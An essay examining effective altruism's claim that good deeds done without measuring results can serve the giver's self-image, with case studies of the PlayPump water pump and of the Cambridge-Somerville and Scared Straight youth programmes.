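# Effective altruism's warning that unmeasured good deeds can serve the giver's self-image

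## What effective altruism warns against

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most with given resources, and then doing it. The name also covers the movement of donors, charity evaluators, academics, and people who choose their careers on the same basis. Its members warn that people who do good by intuition often get a good feeling, a flattering view of themselves or the esteem of others, while the people they mean to help get much less than they could have. They recommend measuring results and comparing problems before choosing one to work on.

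Effective altruism differs from ordinary goodwill in two ways. It is maximising, meaning that it aims for the best available result, not just a good one. It is also impartial, giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them and however near they are. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) qualifies both features in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. He applies maximising only to the resources a person has set aside for doing good, so someone who gives away one per cent of their income can be an effective altruist about that one per cent. He treats impartiality as a working hypothesis.

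### Origins

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), by the philosopher Peter Singer, is the movement's best-known text and is some forty years older than its name. Singer wrote about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people refugees. Donors and governments had sent about £65 million, but keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million. Singer argued that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. A man who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if he muddies his clothes, and Singer could find no reason why it should matter if the child is ten thousand miles away. He also objected that people praise donors as generous and don't blame those who keep their money, when by his principle donors have only done what they ought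 to do.

Singer's essay is mostly about how much people should give. According to *What's bad about being good?*, the University of St Andrews' 2017 feature on the movement, writers on the ethics of charity had only recently begun to ask where to give as well. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them, started in 2007. Judy Valente reported for American public television in 2015 that its founders, who worked in hedge funds, had wanted to give away a good part of their money but found too little data to judge most charities. In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the organisations they think will use it best. Two years later MacAskill and others needed a legal entity to cover both Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group. Seventeen people voted on what to call it,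 and their choice, "Centre for Effective Altruism", gave the movement its name.

In 2015, MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* brought effective altruism to a wider public. The two writers differ somewhat on what it is. Singer opens his book with the idea that "we should do the most good we can", which is a claim about duty. MacAskill defines effective altruism as a project, which people may take up without thinking that anyone is obliged to. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 effective altruists, who volunteered and so were not a random sample, 56.5 per cent saw it more as a duty and 37.7 per cent more as an opportunity. The warning about self-image applies on either view, since it concerns people who have already decided to help.

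### The argument in four steps

1. Good deeds reward the doer with a warm glow, a better self-image and a better social image.
2. These rewards do not depend on what the deeds achieve.
3. So a person who follows the rewards can do little good, or none, and never notice.
4. Measuring results, and comparing causes before choosing one, corrects this.

Giving can bring three rewards that are easy to confuse. Warm glow is the satisfaction a person gets from giving, whatever the gift achieves. James Andreoni's *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) largely established the term in economics, and put warm glow beside guilt, sympathy and social pressure as a reason why people donate. Self-image is what a person believes about their own goodness, and an act serves it when it supports that belief. Social image, also called status or reputation, is what others believe about that person's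 goodness. A person can get one of these rewards without another. A woman who gives in secret gains no reputation from it but may think better of herself for years. A man who gives grudgingly because his colleagues are watching may gain in reputation and feel no warm glow.

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole gathered evidence that concern for image influences good deeds. Anonymous gifts typically make up less than one per cent of donations. Postal voting made it easier to vote in Switzerland, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and in small communes it fell.

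Their model of such behaviour also helps with the second step. In the simplest case, with no payment involved, a person chooses the contribution *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

*v·a − C(a) + μ·E(v | a)*

*C(a)* is what the contribution costs them, and *v* is how much they value contributing. *E(v | a)* is the *v* that onlookers infer from seeing *a*, and *μ* is how much the person cares about that inference. For self-image the formula stays the same, except that the onlooker is the person's own later self, who remembers what they did better than why they did it. The value *v* has two parts: a joy of giving, and a concern for the public good to which the contribution adds. (Bénabou and Tirole suspect that "warm glow" in everyday speech is mostly the image term. In the narrower sense defined above, it is the joy of giving.)

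Bénabou and Tirole assume that each unit contributed produces one unit of good, an assumption effective altruists doubt. Suppose instead that it produces *e* units, where *e* may be large, tiny or negative. Then *e* multiplies only one of the giver's motives, concern for the good produced. The joy of giving doesn't change, and neither does what onlookers infer about the giver's character, as long as they see the contribution and not the result.

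An experiment with blood donors, which Bénabou and Tirole discuss, fits this picture. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a donor programme. Among women, 52 per cent agreed when there was no payment, 30 per cent when they were offered about $7, and 53 per cent when they could pass the $7 on to a cancer charity. The men's rates varied much less (28, 37 and 33 per cent). A bag of blood does the patient the same good in all three conditions, but the payment changes how donating reflects on the donor. To explain why women responded more than men, Bénabou and Tirole have to assume that women care more about being seen, and seeing themselves, as compassionate, which the experiment did not test. Still, concern for patients can hardly explain the change among women.

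If givers or their friends learned the results of giving, self-image and social image could come to depend on those results, but people do not always want to learn them. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues in which people could stay ignorant of how their choices affected others. Many apparent altruists chose not to know and then behaved selfishly.

The third step is that donors lack the feedback buyers get. Someone who buys a bad phone finds out by using it, but a donor's money goes to help somebody else, often on another continent. Singer told Valente that people who give simply "to get a warm glow" don't know whether their gift does good. The PlayPump, a roundabout meant to draw water for African villages, became the movement's favourite example. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, the psychologists Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola (2024) compare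 such a donor to someone who pays $100,000 for a $1,000 smartphone. They take the ratio from surveys in which experts judged the best charities to be at least 100 times more effective than the average one. Expert opinions are no substitute for measuring each charity, but even if the true ratio were ten, a donor who chose an average charity would do only a tenth of the good the money could have done.

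The impact of an act is the difference it makes to those affected, compared with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). A charity that treats 1,000 people whom the government would have treated anyway has had little impact, even if the patients are grateful. The counterfactual is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it. A randomised trial estimates it by letting chance decide who receives a programme, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the programme. But even a good trial of a pill does not show who would otherwise have paid for it. In *The Effective Altruist’s Political Problem*, the political philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2020) notes that GiveWell had admitted to having little information on whether governments would have stepped in for two of its own top charities.

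Cost-effectiveness is the good achieved per unit of money, measured for example by the cost of averting one death. Where programmes prevent illness as well as death, health economists often count in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In the St Andrews feature's example, a donor with $100,000 can probably provide two blind people with guide dogs, or prevent at least 1,000 people from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. That is $50,000 a person against $100 or less. Both charities in this example deal with blindness. Cause prioritisation compares different problems, or causes, such as malaria, homelessness and factory farming, by how much good extra resources would do in each, before choosing one. It is more contentious because it has to weigh different sorts of good against each other, and it is how Singer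 came to criticise Make-A-Wish, which grants the wishes of very sick children.

### The motives and the advice

The first three steps depend on a claim about what motivates people. The fourth is advice, which could be right even if that claim were false.

A donor with no vanity, who gets no pleasure from giving and tells no one about it, can still pick a charity that does a hundredth as much good as another she could have chosen. Schubert and Caviola explain most ineffective giving with little mention of self-regard. In their account, people treat charity as a matter of taste, more like choosing a restaurant than choosing a pension. They respond weakly to scale, even to a hundredfold difference, and sympathize with those nearby. They dislike turning down one worthy cause for another, and many mistake low administrative costs for effectiveness.

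The St Andrews philosopher Theron Pummer argues for comparing charities without appealing to motives. Suppose someone can sacrifice an arm to stop a runaway train from killing one child, or sacrifice the same arm to save three others. They may not be obliged to give up the arm at all, but if they do, it would be wrong to save the one, since saving the three requires no greater sacrifice. Pummer thinks the same applies to two charities when giving to the more effective one requires no extra sacrifice from the donor. He makes an exception when it does, as when only the less effective charity serves a cause close to the donor's heart. The exception would not cover a choice between two cancer charities if the donor cares about cancer and not about one of the charities in particular.

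Effective altruism might also be right about donors' motives and still give poor advice. Lechterman argues that methods built on measurement favour programmes such as bed nets and deworming over political reform, and that free health services from abroad can reduce the pressure on a state to provide its own. If he is right, a donor who follows the measurements may do less good than she thinks. Whether this happens is a question for development economists, and showing that donors are vain does not help answer it.

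### Kant's "dear self"

The suspicion that good deeds can be self-regarding is much older than effective altruism. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes people so sympathetic by nature that they take "an inner gratification in spreading joy around them", with no thought of vanity or advantage. He says their kindness deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth, because they act from inclination, not duty. He classes it with the desire for honour, which may or may not serve the common good.

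Further on, Kant doubts that anyone can be sure of having acted from duty even once. A person may search their conscience and find no motive except duty strong enough to have moved them to a great sacrifice. A "covert impulse of self-love" may still have been the real cause, since people like to credit themselves with the nobler motive. When we look closely at human actions, he writes, "everywhere one runs into the dear self". He claims only that experience can never rule self-love out, not that it is always at work.

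Effective altruists also suspect that good deeds can serve the giver's self-image, but they draw a different lesson than Kant. For Kant, an action's moral worth lies in the principle behind it, not in its hoped-for effect, so he would not judge that worth by counting the lives saved. An effective altruist cares first about the people being helped. If a vain man pays for a mosquito net that saves a child, his vanity does the child no harm. Still, Kant's doubt about introspection supports measuring results in one respect. If donors cannot reliably examine their own motives, it makes sense to examine the results, which other people can check.

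The twentieth-century British philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "moral self-indulgence" for something close to the dear self. He meant acting out of concern for one's own moral character instead of for the people or things at stake. Merely enjoying a good deed does not count, because the giver's own goodness must be the point of the act.

### Buying good feeling, status and results separately

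The warning doesn't require anyone to give up the good feeling that comes from giving. In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the discussion site LessWrong, argued that people should keep buying good feelings ("fuzzies") but budget for them separately from doing good (measured in notional units, "utilons").

Yudkowsky begins with an old puzzle about a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen, when she could work that hour instead and donate enough to hire someone for longer. He allows her the hour if it keeps her motivated, provided that she also donates some of what she earns. He then gives an example of his own. On a walk, he saw a parked car with its boot wide open and knocked at the house to tell the owner. Because he already worked for a nonprofit, he could not defend this as the best use of his minute. He defends it as a "selfish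 good deed" that restores his willpower and keeps him from becoming an altruist only in theory. To his surprise, he still felt good about the deed after admitting this.

For good feeling, he advises a newly made billionaire to find a hard-working woman who is about to drop out of college because her husband's hours have been cut, and to give her a $10,000 cheque in person but anonymously. For status, the billionaire should give $100,000 to whatever charity is most fashionable, such as the X-Prize, a contest for inventors, then go to the press events and brag about it for five years. For results, the billionaire should coldly estimate how much good each charity would do per dollar, give to the best one until its next dollar would do less good than the runner-up's, and then switch to the runner-up.

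Yudkowsky recommends giving at least 20 times as much money for results as for good feeling. A $10,000 cheque to a student would therefore call for at least $200,000 to the most effective charities. He calls the five per cent an overhead for staying altruistic, but justifies the figure only by saying that it seems reasonable. He admits that he has never tested whether his altruism would fade if he walked past open car boots without stopping to help. He leaves status out of the ratio because he doesn't count it as altruism, and treats giving for status as an alternative to buying speedboats.

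Yudkowsky argues for pursuing good feelings, status and doing good separately, because the best option for one is seldom the best for another. In his example, a donor who writes a $10 million cheque to a breast-cancer charity feels less satisfaction than she would from turning one person's life around face to face, and she impresses her friends less than she would by funding a fashionable prize. He also thinks that at least a thousand neglected charities could do orders of magnitude more good with the money, though he names none of them. People without millions can separate these aims on a smaller scale, by volunteering at a soup kitchen for the feeling and buying nice clothes for the status.

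He considers helping because it feels good, to avoid guilt, or to look trustworthy "perfectly legitimate motives". He might give extra credit for true concern, but he would deduct nothing for the other motives, "just so long as people get helped". He adds only that a deed done for the feeling should actually help and do no harm. His objection to the good feeling is that it is a poor guide to where the large sums should go.

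Good feeling and results may not need separate budgets. Yudkowsky concedes that some people may not be able to enjoy a good deed they admit is selfish. Singer reports that many effective altruists enjoy doing good, and in an excerpt from his 2015 book that accompanies Valente's report, he sees no reason to hold it against them. He tells a story about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who believed that people always act in their own interest. When a companion caught him giving alms, Hobbes explained that it pleased him to see the beggar happy. Singer imagines a Hobbes who does this all day until he has run down his fortune, and says we may as well call him an altruist, because his pleasure depends on other people doing better. But Hobbes can see the beggar, while a donor who buys results in Yudkowsky's way will mostly help people she never meets, so her pleasure would have to come from an estimate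 of how much she helped.

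## The PlayPump: a popular charity evaluated late

Hobbes could watch the beggar take his alms, and donors to the PlayPump had something close to that in films and photographs of African children spinning on a merry-go-round while clean water ran from a tap. MacAskill opens *Doing Good Better* with the pump's rise and fall. His account is right in outline, but the evaluations behind it are more mixed than he suggests and contradict him on a few points.

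### The machine and its backers

Ronnie Stuiver, a South African borehole driller, attached a merry-go-round to a pump and exhibited it at an agricultural fair in 1989. Trevor Field, an advertising man, saw it there and licensed the idea. Stanford Biodesign's teaching case *PlayPumps International* (2012) describes the design. As children push the wheel, the pump lifts groundwater into a 2,500-litre tank seven metres above the ground, and people draw it from a tap. Field added the idea of using the tank as a billboard. Advertisers would rent two of its four sides, and the rent would pay for repairs. The other two sides would carry health messages, for instance about HIV.

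The makers rated the pump at 1,400 litres an hour from a depth of 40 metres, with the wheel turning 16 times a minute. Lifting that much water 47 metres (the depth plus the height of the tank) takes about 180 watts before friction losses, roughly what two or three adults can sustain in steady manual work. A crowd of excited children can supply that for a while, but the design needed them to do it for hours every day.

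The journalist Amy Costello (2005), in *South Africa*, reported on the pump for American public television, and viewers around the world responded enthusiastically. Five years later, in FRONTLINE/World's *Southern Africa* (2010), she traced what followed. In September 2006 Laura Bush, then First Lady, announced $16.4 million for PlayPumps. The US government pledged $10 million of it, and $5 million came from the Case Foundation, the foundation of AOL founder Steve Case and his wife Jean. The Cases also created a charity, PlayPumps International, to raise money for the pumps, and the rapper Jay-Z gave a benefit concert. The plan was to spend $60 million on 4,000 pumps in ten countries by 2010, serving up to ten million people, or 2,500 per pump.

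*PlayPumps Alliance*, a fact sheet on the project from the American aid agency USAID, has a "Results" box that lists mostly hopes that women will have time for more productive work, that girls will find it easier to go to school, and that billboards will fund a decade of maintenance. The only achievement anyone had counted was the installation of more than 900 pumps.

### What the evaluators found

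UNICEF sent evaluators to South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia in August and September 2007, a year after Laura Bush's announcement and about twelve years after Field installed his first pump. They inspected pumps and interviewed villagers, teachers, officials and the makers. They probably visited only about eight pumps in Zambia, because their percentages for that country (25, 38, 63 and 75) are all rounded multiples of one-eighth.

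UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) calls the pump "innovative and robust" and suggests only minor changes. It broke down less often than the usual village hand pumps. The tap stood well away from the borehole, which made contamination unlikely. Rural children got something to play on, and the water was free.

A PlayPump cost about $14,000, up from $6,500 two years earlier, and the makers had not given UNICEF the cost breakdown it asked for. The same money would have paid for several boreholes or wells with hand pumps. In Mozambique, people involved with the pumps told the evaluators that the tank took about four hours of continuous pumping to fill, which works out at 625 litres an hour, less than half the rated flow.

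When no children were around, women pushed the wheel. Some in South Africa and Mozambique didn't mind, but women in Mozambique found it embarrassing near a public road, where passers-by could not tell they were pumping water. Every woman the evaluators interviewed in Zambia disliked it, and at one site there adults paid children to "play". Children fell off and got cuts and bruises, and one broke an arm. Several people reported that women and children had vomited after spinning.

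At 63 per cent of the Zambian sites, users felt that nobody had consulted them properly, and they preferred the hand pump that the installers had taken away. PlayPumps International mostly put its pumps on boreholes that already had a hand pump. A donor who counted installations would have seen each of these villages as a gain, although a village that swaps a working hand pump for a PlayPump gets no new source of water and may lose a better pump.

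Villagers could not repair the pump themselves and had to contact a contractor through Field's company in South Africa. Three quarters of the Zambian pumps carried no contact details for the repair team, and one school had waited five months for somebody to mend a tap. Three quarters also carried no advertisements, so repairs there depended on income from billboards in busier places. One pump that UNICEF had helped to pay for advertised British American Tobacco, against UNICEF's explicit request. In Mozambique, about 60 per cent of the communities visited had found the repair teams prompt.

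The Skat Foundation, a Swiss consultancy, then studied the pumps in two provinces of Mozambique, where UNICEF and later Save the Children had introduced about 100 of them. Erpf and Obiols (2008), in *Evaluation of the PlayPumps installed in Mozambique*, questioned whether playing children could supply enough energy to keep water coming. Stanford Biodesign quotes their findings. Users complained that collecting water took 114 minutes, up from 47. Women who used to help each other at the hand pump now pumped alone, each filling only her own can. Pregnant, elderly, disabled and sick people went without because they could not manage the wheel. An entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, adds that the evaluators saw no sign that anyone had consulted communities beforehand.

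Neither evaluation was a randomised trial. The 47 and 114 minutes are users' own estimates, and people who resent a new pump may exaggerate the time it costs them. Still, the evaluators in both studies heard the same complaints about heavy work, low flow and lack of consultation, and UNICEF had little reason to criticise a pump it had brought to Mozambique.

MacAskill makes the pump sound worse than this in places. He writes that it often broke down within months and that villagers who had a number to call "never got anyone on the phone". UNICEF, however, found fewer breakdowns than with hand pumps, and some prompt repairs. The probable explanation is that PlayPumps broke rarely but could stay broken for a very long time. FRONTLINE/World quoted an unreleased report for Mozambique's government, apparently the Skat study, which mentions pumps out of use for up to 17 months and calls maintenance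 "a real disaster". The Center for High Impact Philanthropy's *The Importance of Reflective Philanthropy* reports that more than 80 per cent of PlayPumps were working when Costello investigated in 2009. But The World's *The Promise and Perils of Playpump* (2013) describes a Mozambican community whose pump had been broken for six months. Its 150 families were walking 40 minutes to share the next village's water, which the people there resented.

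### Twenty-seven hours a day

In 2009 a commentator in the *Guardian* calculated that children would have to play for 27 hours a day to meet the pump's targets. NYU DRI's *Some NGOs CAN adjust to Failure*, a blog post from a development research institute at New York University, helped to spread the figure. The arithmetic is short:

2,500 people × 15 litres = 37,500 litres a day

37,500 litres ÷ 1,400 litres an hour ≈ 27 hours

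Humanitarian agencies commonly treat 15 litres per person a day as the minimum in an emergency. The figures of 2,500 people per pump and 1,400 litres an hour come from the promoters. The calculation assumes that everyone takes all their water from one pump. At the 625 litres an hour reported in Mozambique, supplying them would take 60 hours of pumping a day.

The 27-hour calculation is correct, but it is weaker evidence against the merry-go-round than people tend to think. MacAskill gives the flow of a Zimbabwe Bush Pump, a well-regarded hand pump, as 1,300 litres an hour, and at that rate it would need almost 29 hours to serve the same number of people. No hand-driven pump could have served the promised 2,500 people. MacAskill presents the 27 hours as the time needed to supply a typical village, but a community hand pump normally serves 200 to 500 people. For 300 people, a PlayPump would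 have to turn for a little over three hours a day at its rated flow, or about seven at the Mozambican flow. Seven hours is a lot to ask of children at play. The *Cape Argus* newspaper rejected the *Guardian*'s conclusion in IOL's *Water delivery is child's play*, asserting that play supplied enough water in practice, but it gave no measurements.

A better test is to compare the PlayPump directly with a hand pump. Owen Scott, an aid worker in Malawi with Engineers Without Borders Canada, filmed an able-bodied man filling a 20-litre bucket at each. The hand pump took 28 seconds and the PlayPump took 3 minutes 27 seconds.

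| Basis of the figure | PlayPump, litres an hour | Hand pump, litres an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' rating | 1,400 | – |
| Time to fill the tank in Mozambique (UNICEF) | 625 | – |
| Scott's bucket test in Malawi (Stanford Biodesign) | about 350 | about 2,570 |
| Pumps of equal cylinder size (MacAskill) | about 260 | 1,300 |

The test is hard on the PlayPump because one man is pushing a wheel built for several children, though women in Mozambique and Malawi often worked it in much the same way. In the two direct comparisons, the hand pump delivers five to seven times as much water. The charity WaterAid estimated that the price of one PlayPump would buy at least four wells with hand pumps. Together, these figures mean that $14,000 spent on hand pumps buys some 20 to 30 times as much pumping capacity. Even if the two pumps delivered water at the same rate, the money would buy four times as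 much capacity in hand pumps.

Hand pumps have also disappointed. MCC's *Increasing access to safer water in rural Mozambique* (2014), an evaluation for an American government aid agency, found that new hand pumps gave people safer water and saved them time. But the health gains planners had predicted did not appear, partly because villagers kept using unsafe sources as well. MCC also found no effect on median household income.

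### The handover

UNICEF's evaluation circulated among the major funders, yet PlayPumps International kept raising money towards its goal of 4,000 pumps. Save the Children had installed dozens in Mozambique, and all of them were working in December 2007. By the time its country director spoke to Costello, only 13 were working. The Mozambican report partly blamed Save the Children for not testing the sites properly, and Field said he had warned it that they would never work. Save the Children and Field both asked PlayPumps International to pay for replacing the dead pumps, but it refused to release the money.

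The retreat began in 2009. In May the board brought in a new chief executive. At the end of the summer, Jean Case admitted on the Case Foundation's website that contractors could not keep up with repairs. In October PlayPumps International announced that it would give its technology and some funds to Water For People, a charity that would offer the pump as one option among several. In *An Update from PPI* (2009), staff told donors that some of the money they had given for Mozambique might go to Malawi. MacAskill praises the closure as a response to critical coverage, above all Costello's second documentary, but the documentary aired in June 2010, eight months after the handover, though she had been asking questions well before then. By the time it aired, villagers in Mozambique were getting their old hand pumps back.

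Jean Case published a fuller admission in May 2010, conceding that the project had fallen well short of its goals and that the pump suited large primary schools better than other places. She also maintained that "hundreds of African communities now have greater access to clean water", but she did not subtract the communities that already had a working pump.

Field's organisation carried on in South Africa, now as a non-profit called Roundabout Water Solutions (2025). In September 2025 it installed a PlayPump at Emfuleni Primary School in Mpumalanga province, which has just over 360 pupils and staff. The school's electric pump had broken down often and cost too much to run. This is close to the use that UNICEF recommended, since the pump is in a school and did not replace a hand pump. If each person uses five litres during the school day, the wheel must turn for about an hour and a quarter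 at its rated flow, or three hours at the Mozambican one. The organisation reports plausible benefits, but it supplies the pump and does not compare it with alternatives such as a solar pump at the same price.

### Misled or vain?

The PlayPump case supports the second and third steps of effective altruism's argument, that givers are rewarded whether or not their gifts work and that they may never notice the difference. The PlayPump attracted prizes, celebrity support and $16.4 million, none of which was evidence that anyone had more water.

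The case offers much less evidence about why people gave. Field paid for several early pumps himself, and MacAskill observes that even the campaign's critics would not accuse him or his supporters of bad intentions. MacAskill thinks emotion and the thrill of a new technology took the place of facts, which can happen to someone with no interest in looking good.

Even donors who visited a PlayPump could be misled. The Skat evaluators noticed that when they walked towards one, children who had been sitting and chatting on it jumped up and spun it very fast, as adults had told them to. Scott saw much the same in Malawi whenever a foreigner with a camera arrived, and assumed that it stopped when he left. Steve and Jean Case had visited a pump before they funded it. "As soon as they saw it in action, they were sold," Field told MacAskill. Published accounts could also mislead. *When Innovation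 is Child's Play*, published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, credits PlayPumps with transforming over a million lives, and attributes its story of one grateful village to the "journalist" Kristina Gubic. FRONTLINE/World interviewed a Kristina Gubic who had been communications manager for PlayPumps South Africa. She told Costello that she had come across pumps that did not work and had felt pressure to install as many as possible.

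Two of the American teenagers whose group gave PlayPumps a grant in 2008 later described their motives in *Youth Perspectives in Philanthropy*. Eric Miller wrote that he "fell in love" with the project. Carly Rushford wrote that everyone likes to feel good and to think they are making a difference, which is the closest thing on record to an admission of warm glow. But she also wrote that the group researched charities and always looked at how many people each one served. By that measure the PlayPump did well. At $14,000 for 2,500 people it cost $5.60 a head, while a hand pump at a quarter of the price, serving 200 to 500 people, cost between $7 and $17.50 a head. A donor who cared only about cost-effectiveness, and who trusted the charity's figures, would have chosen the PlayPump. Measuring results would have helped only if someone other than the promoters had done it, as Scott did with a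 bucket test that took less than four minutes.

In his doctoral thesis, *Radical Plumbers and PlayPumps*, Borland (2011) puts more weight on image, arguing that the pump served its producers, its partners and its image among rich-world audiences ahead of its users. But he is writing about the pump's image, and a donor can be drawn to an appealing picture of children without wanting a flattering picture of herself.

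The decision to continue after UNICEF's evaluation looks more suspicious, since by then the funders had been told of the problems. But UNICEF had asked for the programme to be revised, not ended, and an honest optimist could have read the evaluation as a list of things to fix. The Columbia Water Center warned against being "overly critical" of funders who had tried something new. New ideas do need trials, but UNICEF had advised keeping the pump at the pilot stage outside South Africa, and the risk of expanding faster fell on villagers who had lost their hand pumps. In the Case Foundation's 2010 admission of failure, Jean Case wrote that when a project falls short "you can't help but worry about what people will think". That worry gives a funder a reason to be slow to admit failure, but it does not tell us why she gave in the first place.

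## Youth programmes that felt helpful and did harm

Villagers could tell that a PlayPump was worse than a hand pump because they had used both, but most people who receive help can't make such a comparison. A boy who gets a counsellor cannot also grow up without one, so neither he nor the counsellor can see what the counselling changed. Two American programmes for boys at risk of crime had warm admirers, including former participants. When researchers compared participants with similar boys who had not taken part, they found no benefit from either programme and signs of harm from both.

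### Matched pairs and a coin toss

Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician who also taught social ethics, had no faith in reformatories. A study of men from the Massachusetts Reformatory had found that 80 per cent went back to crime within five to fifteen years. Cabot believed that a good adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble if the friendship began early enough. In 1935 he founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to test this, using $500,000 from a foundation named after his late wife. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, call the study the first randomised experiment in criminology.

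The study took in 650 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, two cities next to Boston. Teachers rated about half of them "difficult" and half "average", and the study included both groups so that taking part would not brand a boy as a delinquent. Staff psychologists scored each boy on 142 traits, including his health, his temper and his father's job, and used the scores to match the boys into 325 pairs as alike as possible. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor, and the other boy served as a comparison. The staff did not follow the coin toss for 48 boys, most of them brothers, whom they kept together in one group.

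The counsellors were paid professionals who visited each treated boy about twice a month, for five and a half years on average. They took the boys on trips, tutored them in reading and arithmetic, played games with them, sent some to summer camp, encouraged them to go to church and advised their parents. The untreated boys got none of this. The programme began in June 1939, a few weeks after Cabot's death, and ran until the end of 1945. In 1942 petrol rationing forced the staff to cut it to 253 pairs, dropping each treated boy together with his match.

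Cabot was sure the programme would work, but he still designed a test that could prove him wrong, so he is a poor example of a man protecting his self-image.

### Thirty years later

The first two follow-ups found little difference between the groups. By 1948, 96 of the treated boys and 92 of the untreated had appeared in court. By 1956, 107 treated and 95 untreated men had been convicted of a serious crime, though the treated men had slightly fewer convictions in total.

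Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, tried again in the 1970s, expecting that a longer view and better computers would at last reveal the benefits. Her team searched old phone books and death registers, and by 1979 had found records for 494 of the 506 men. According to Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, one man's family said he had died in a car crash in Canada, but McCord's assistant, Richard Parente, eventually interviewed him in a Cambridge bar. The family had disowned him when he went to prison.

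The treated men remembered their counsellors fondly, and some told Parente, unprompted, that they would have gone to prison otherwise. About two thirds felt the project had helped them, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995). That must mean two thirds of those who replied, since only 343 men across both groups gave an interview or received a questionnaire.

But in the results McCord published in 1978 and 1981, treated men were more likely than untreated men to show symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness, and stress-related disorders such as high blood pressure or heart trouble. They had less prestigious jobs, found their work less satisfying, and more often died before the age of 35. Among men with at least one conviction, the treated were more likely to have another. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reported that 42 per cent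 of treated men had suffered at least one of several bad outcomes, against 32 per cent of untreated men. McCord later said, "It was so surprising that I began from scratch a second time."

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

McCord's son Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, a philosopher who helped to trace the men, says that the treated group did significantly worse on all seven things she measured, including marriage. The published findings are narrower. Welsh and colleagues do not list marriage among them, and the crime finding applies only to men who had already offended once. This weakens the crime finding, because the coin toss made the two whole groups comparable, but not the offenders within them. McCord's 1978 analysis also ignored the pairing, for unknown reasons, but she restored it in 1981.

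Sayre-McCord adds that the boys treated longest fared worst. But the length of treatment was not assigned at random, and counsellors may have kept working with the boys who needed them most.

The treated and untreated boys may have differed slightly from the start. The criminologist Denise Gottfredson checked 20 of the original variables and found that 19 slightly favoured the untreated boys. In the final sample, 56 per cent of treated boys lived with both parents, compared with 63 per cent of untreated boys. Differences like these could account for part of the gap between the groups thirty years later.

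The latest follow-up looked only at deaths. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, traced the men to the end of 2017, when 446 of the 506 had died. The median age at death was 69 for treated men and 70 for untreated men, and they found no statistically significant differences. They concluded that the earlier harm had not persisted. But if McCord's finding on deaths before 35 was real, some trace of it should remain, because the later follow-up still counts those deaths. Eighteen treated men and 14 untreated men died before 40, a gap that chance could easily produce. Over the whole period, the treated men died at an estimated 1.18 times the rate of the others, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.41, which is compatible with either no effect or a modest harm.

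The study is good evidence that five years of friendly counselling did not keep these boys out of trouble, and weaker evidence that it harmed them.

### What might have gone wrong

One of several explanations McCord tested was disappointed expectations. The counsellors were better off than the boys, and may have taught them to hope for satisfying careers, travel and marriage for love, which few boys from poor families in Somerville could expect. She found some support for this.

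Later she came to favour another explanation, the summer camps. Boys who brag about stealing or fighting can win other boys' admiration, which criminologists call deviancy training, and a camp gives them long unsupervised hours to do it in. Most of the harm seemed to fall on boys who had gone to camp, but counsellors chose who went. If they tended to send the wilder boys, those boys might have turned out worse anyway, and comparing them with their untreated matches, whom nobody had selected in the same way, would be misleading. Gottfredson (2010) looked for deviancy training in an after-school programme and found it, which makes McCord's explanation more plausible but does not show that it accounts for the harm in Cambridge and Somerville.

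### Scared Straight

Scared Straight, which began in the 1970s, tried to frighten teenagers out of crime. At Rahway State Prison in New Jersey, inmates serving long sentences shouted at visiting teenagers about the violence of prison life. A 1978 documentary, *Scared Straight!*, won an Academy Award and reported that 16 of its 17 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for three months. Other states copied the visits. But the film had no comparison group, and many teenagers with a record get through three months without another offence. The criminologist James Finckenauer compared young people who visited Rahway with others who did not, and found that 41 per cent of the visitors offended again within six months, against 11 per cent of the others.

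The random assignment in Finckenauer's study partly broke down, but other researchers ran similar tests. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine American trials with 946 participants aged 14 to 20. Seven of the trials reported reoffending in a form that could be pooled, and in those the visits multiplied the odds of a new offence by about 1.7. If 30 out of 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, the odds are 30 to 70, and multiplying them by 1.7 gives about 42 offenders in 100.

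In the Cochrane version of their review, Petrosino and colleagues checked whether the result depended on weak trials. Without the badly randomised trial, the odds ratio fell to 1.47, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 2.11, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Without a trial that had lost many participants it rose to 1.96, and without both it was 1.68. In the example above, these estimates mean 39 to 46 offenders in 100 instead of 30, so none of them suggests that the visits help.

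*Scared Straight programmes*, a summary by the evaluation unit PERU at Manchester Metropolitan University, reports that the newest trial dates from 1983. The trials followed participants for 3 to 24 months and counted how many offended again, but not how often or how seriously. Nobody knows why the prison visits would cause crime. A modern programme might have different effects, but its supporters would need a trial to show that.

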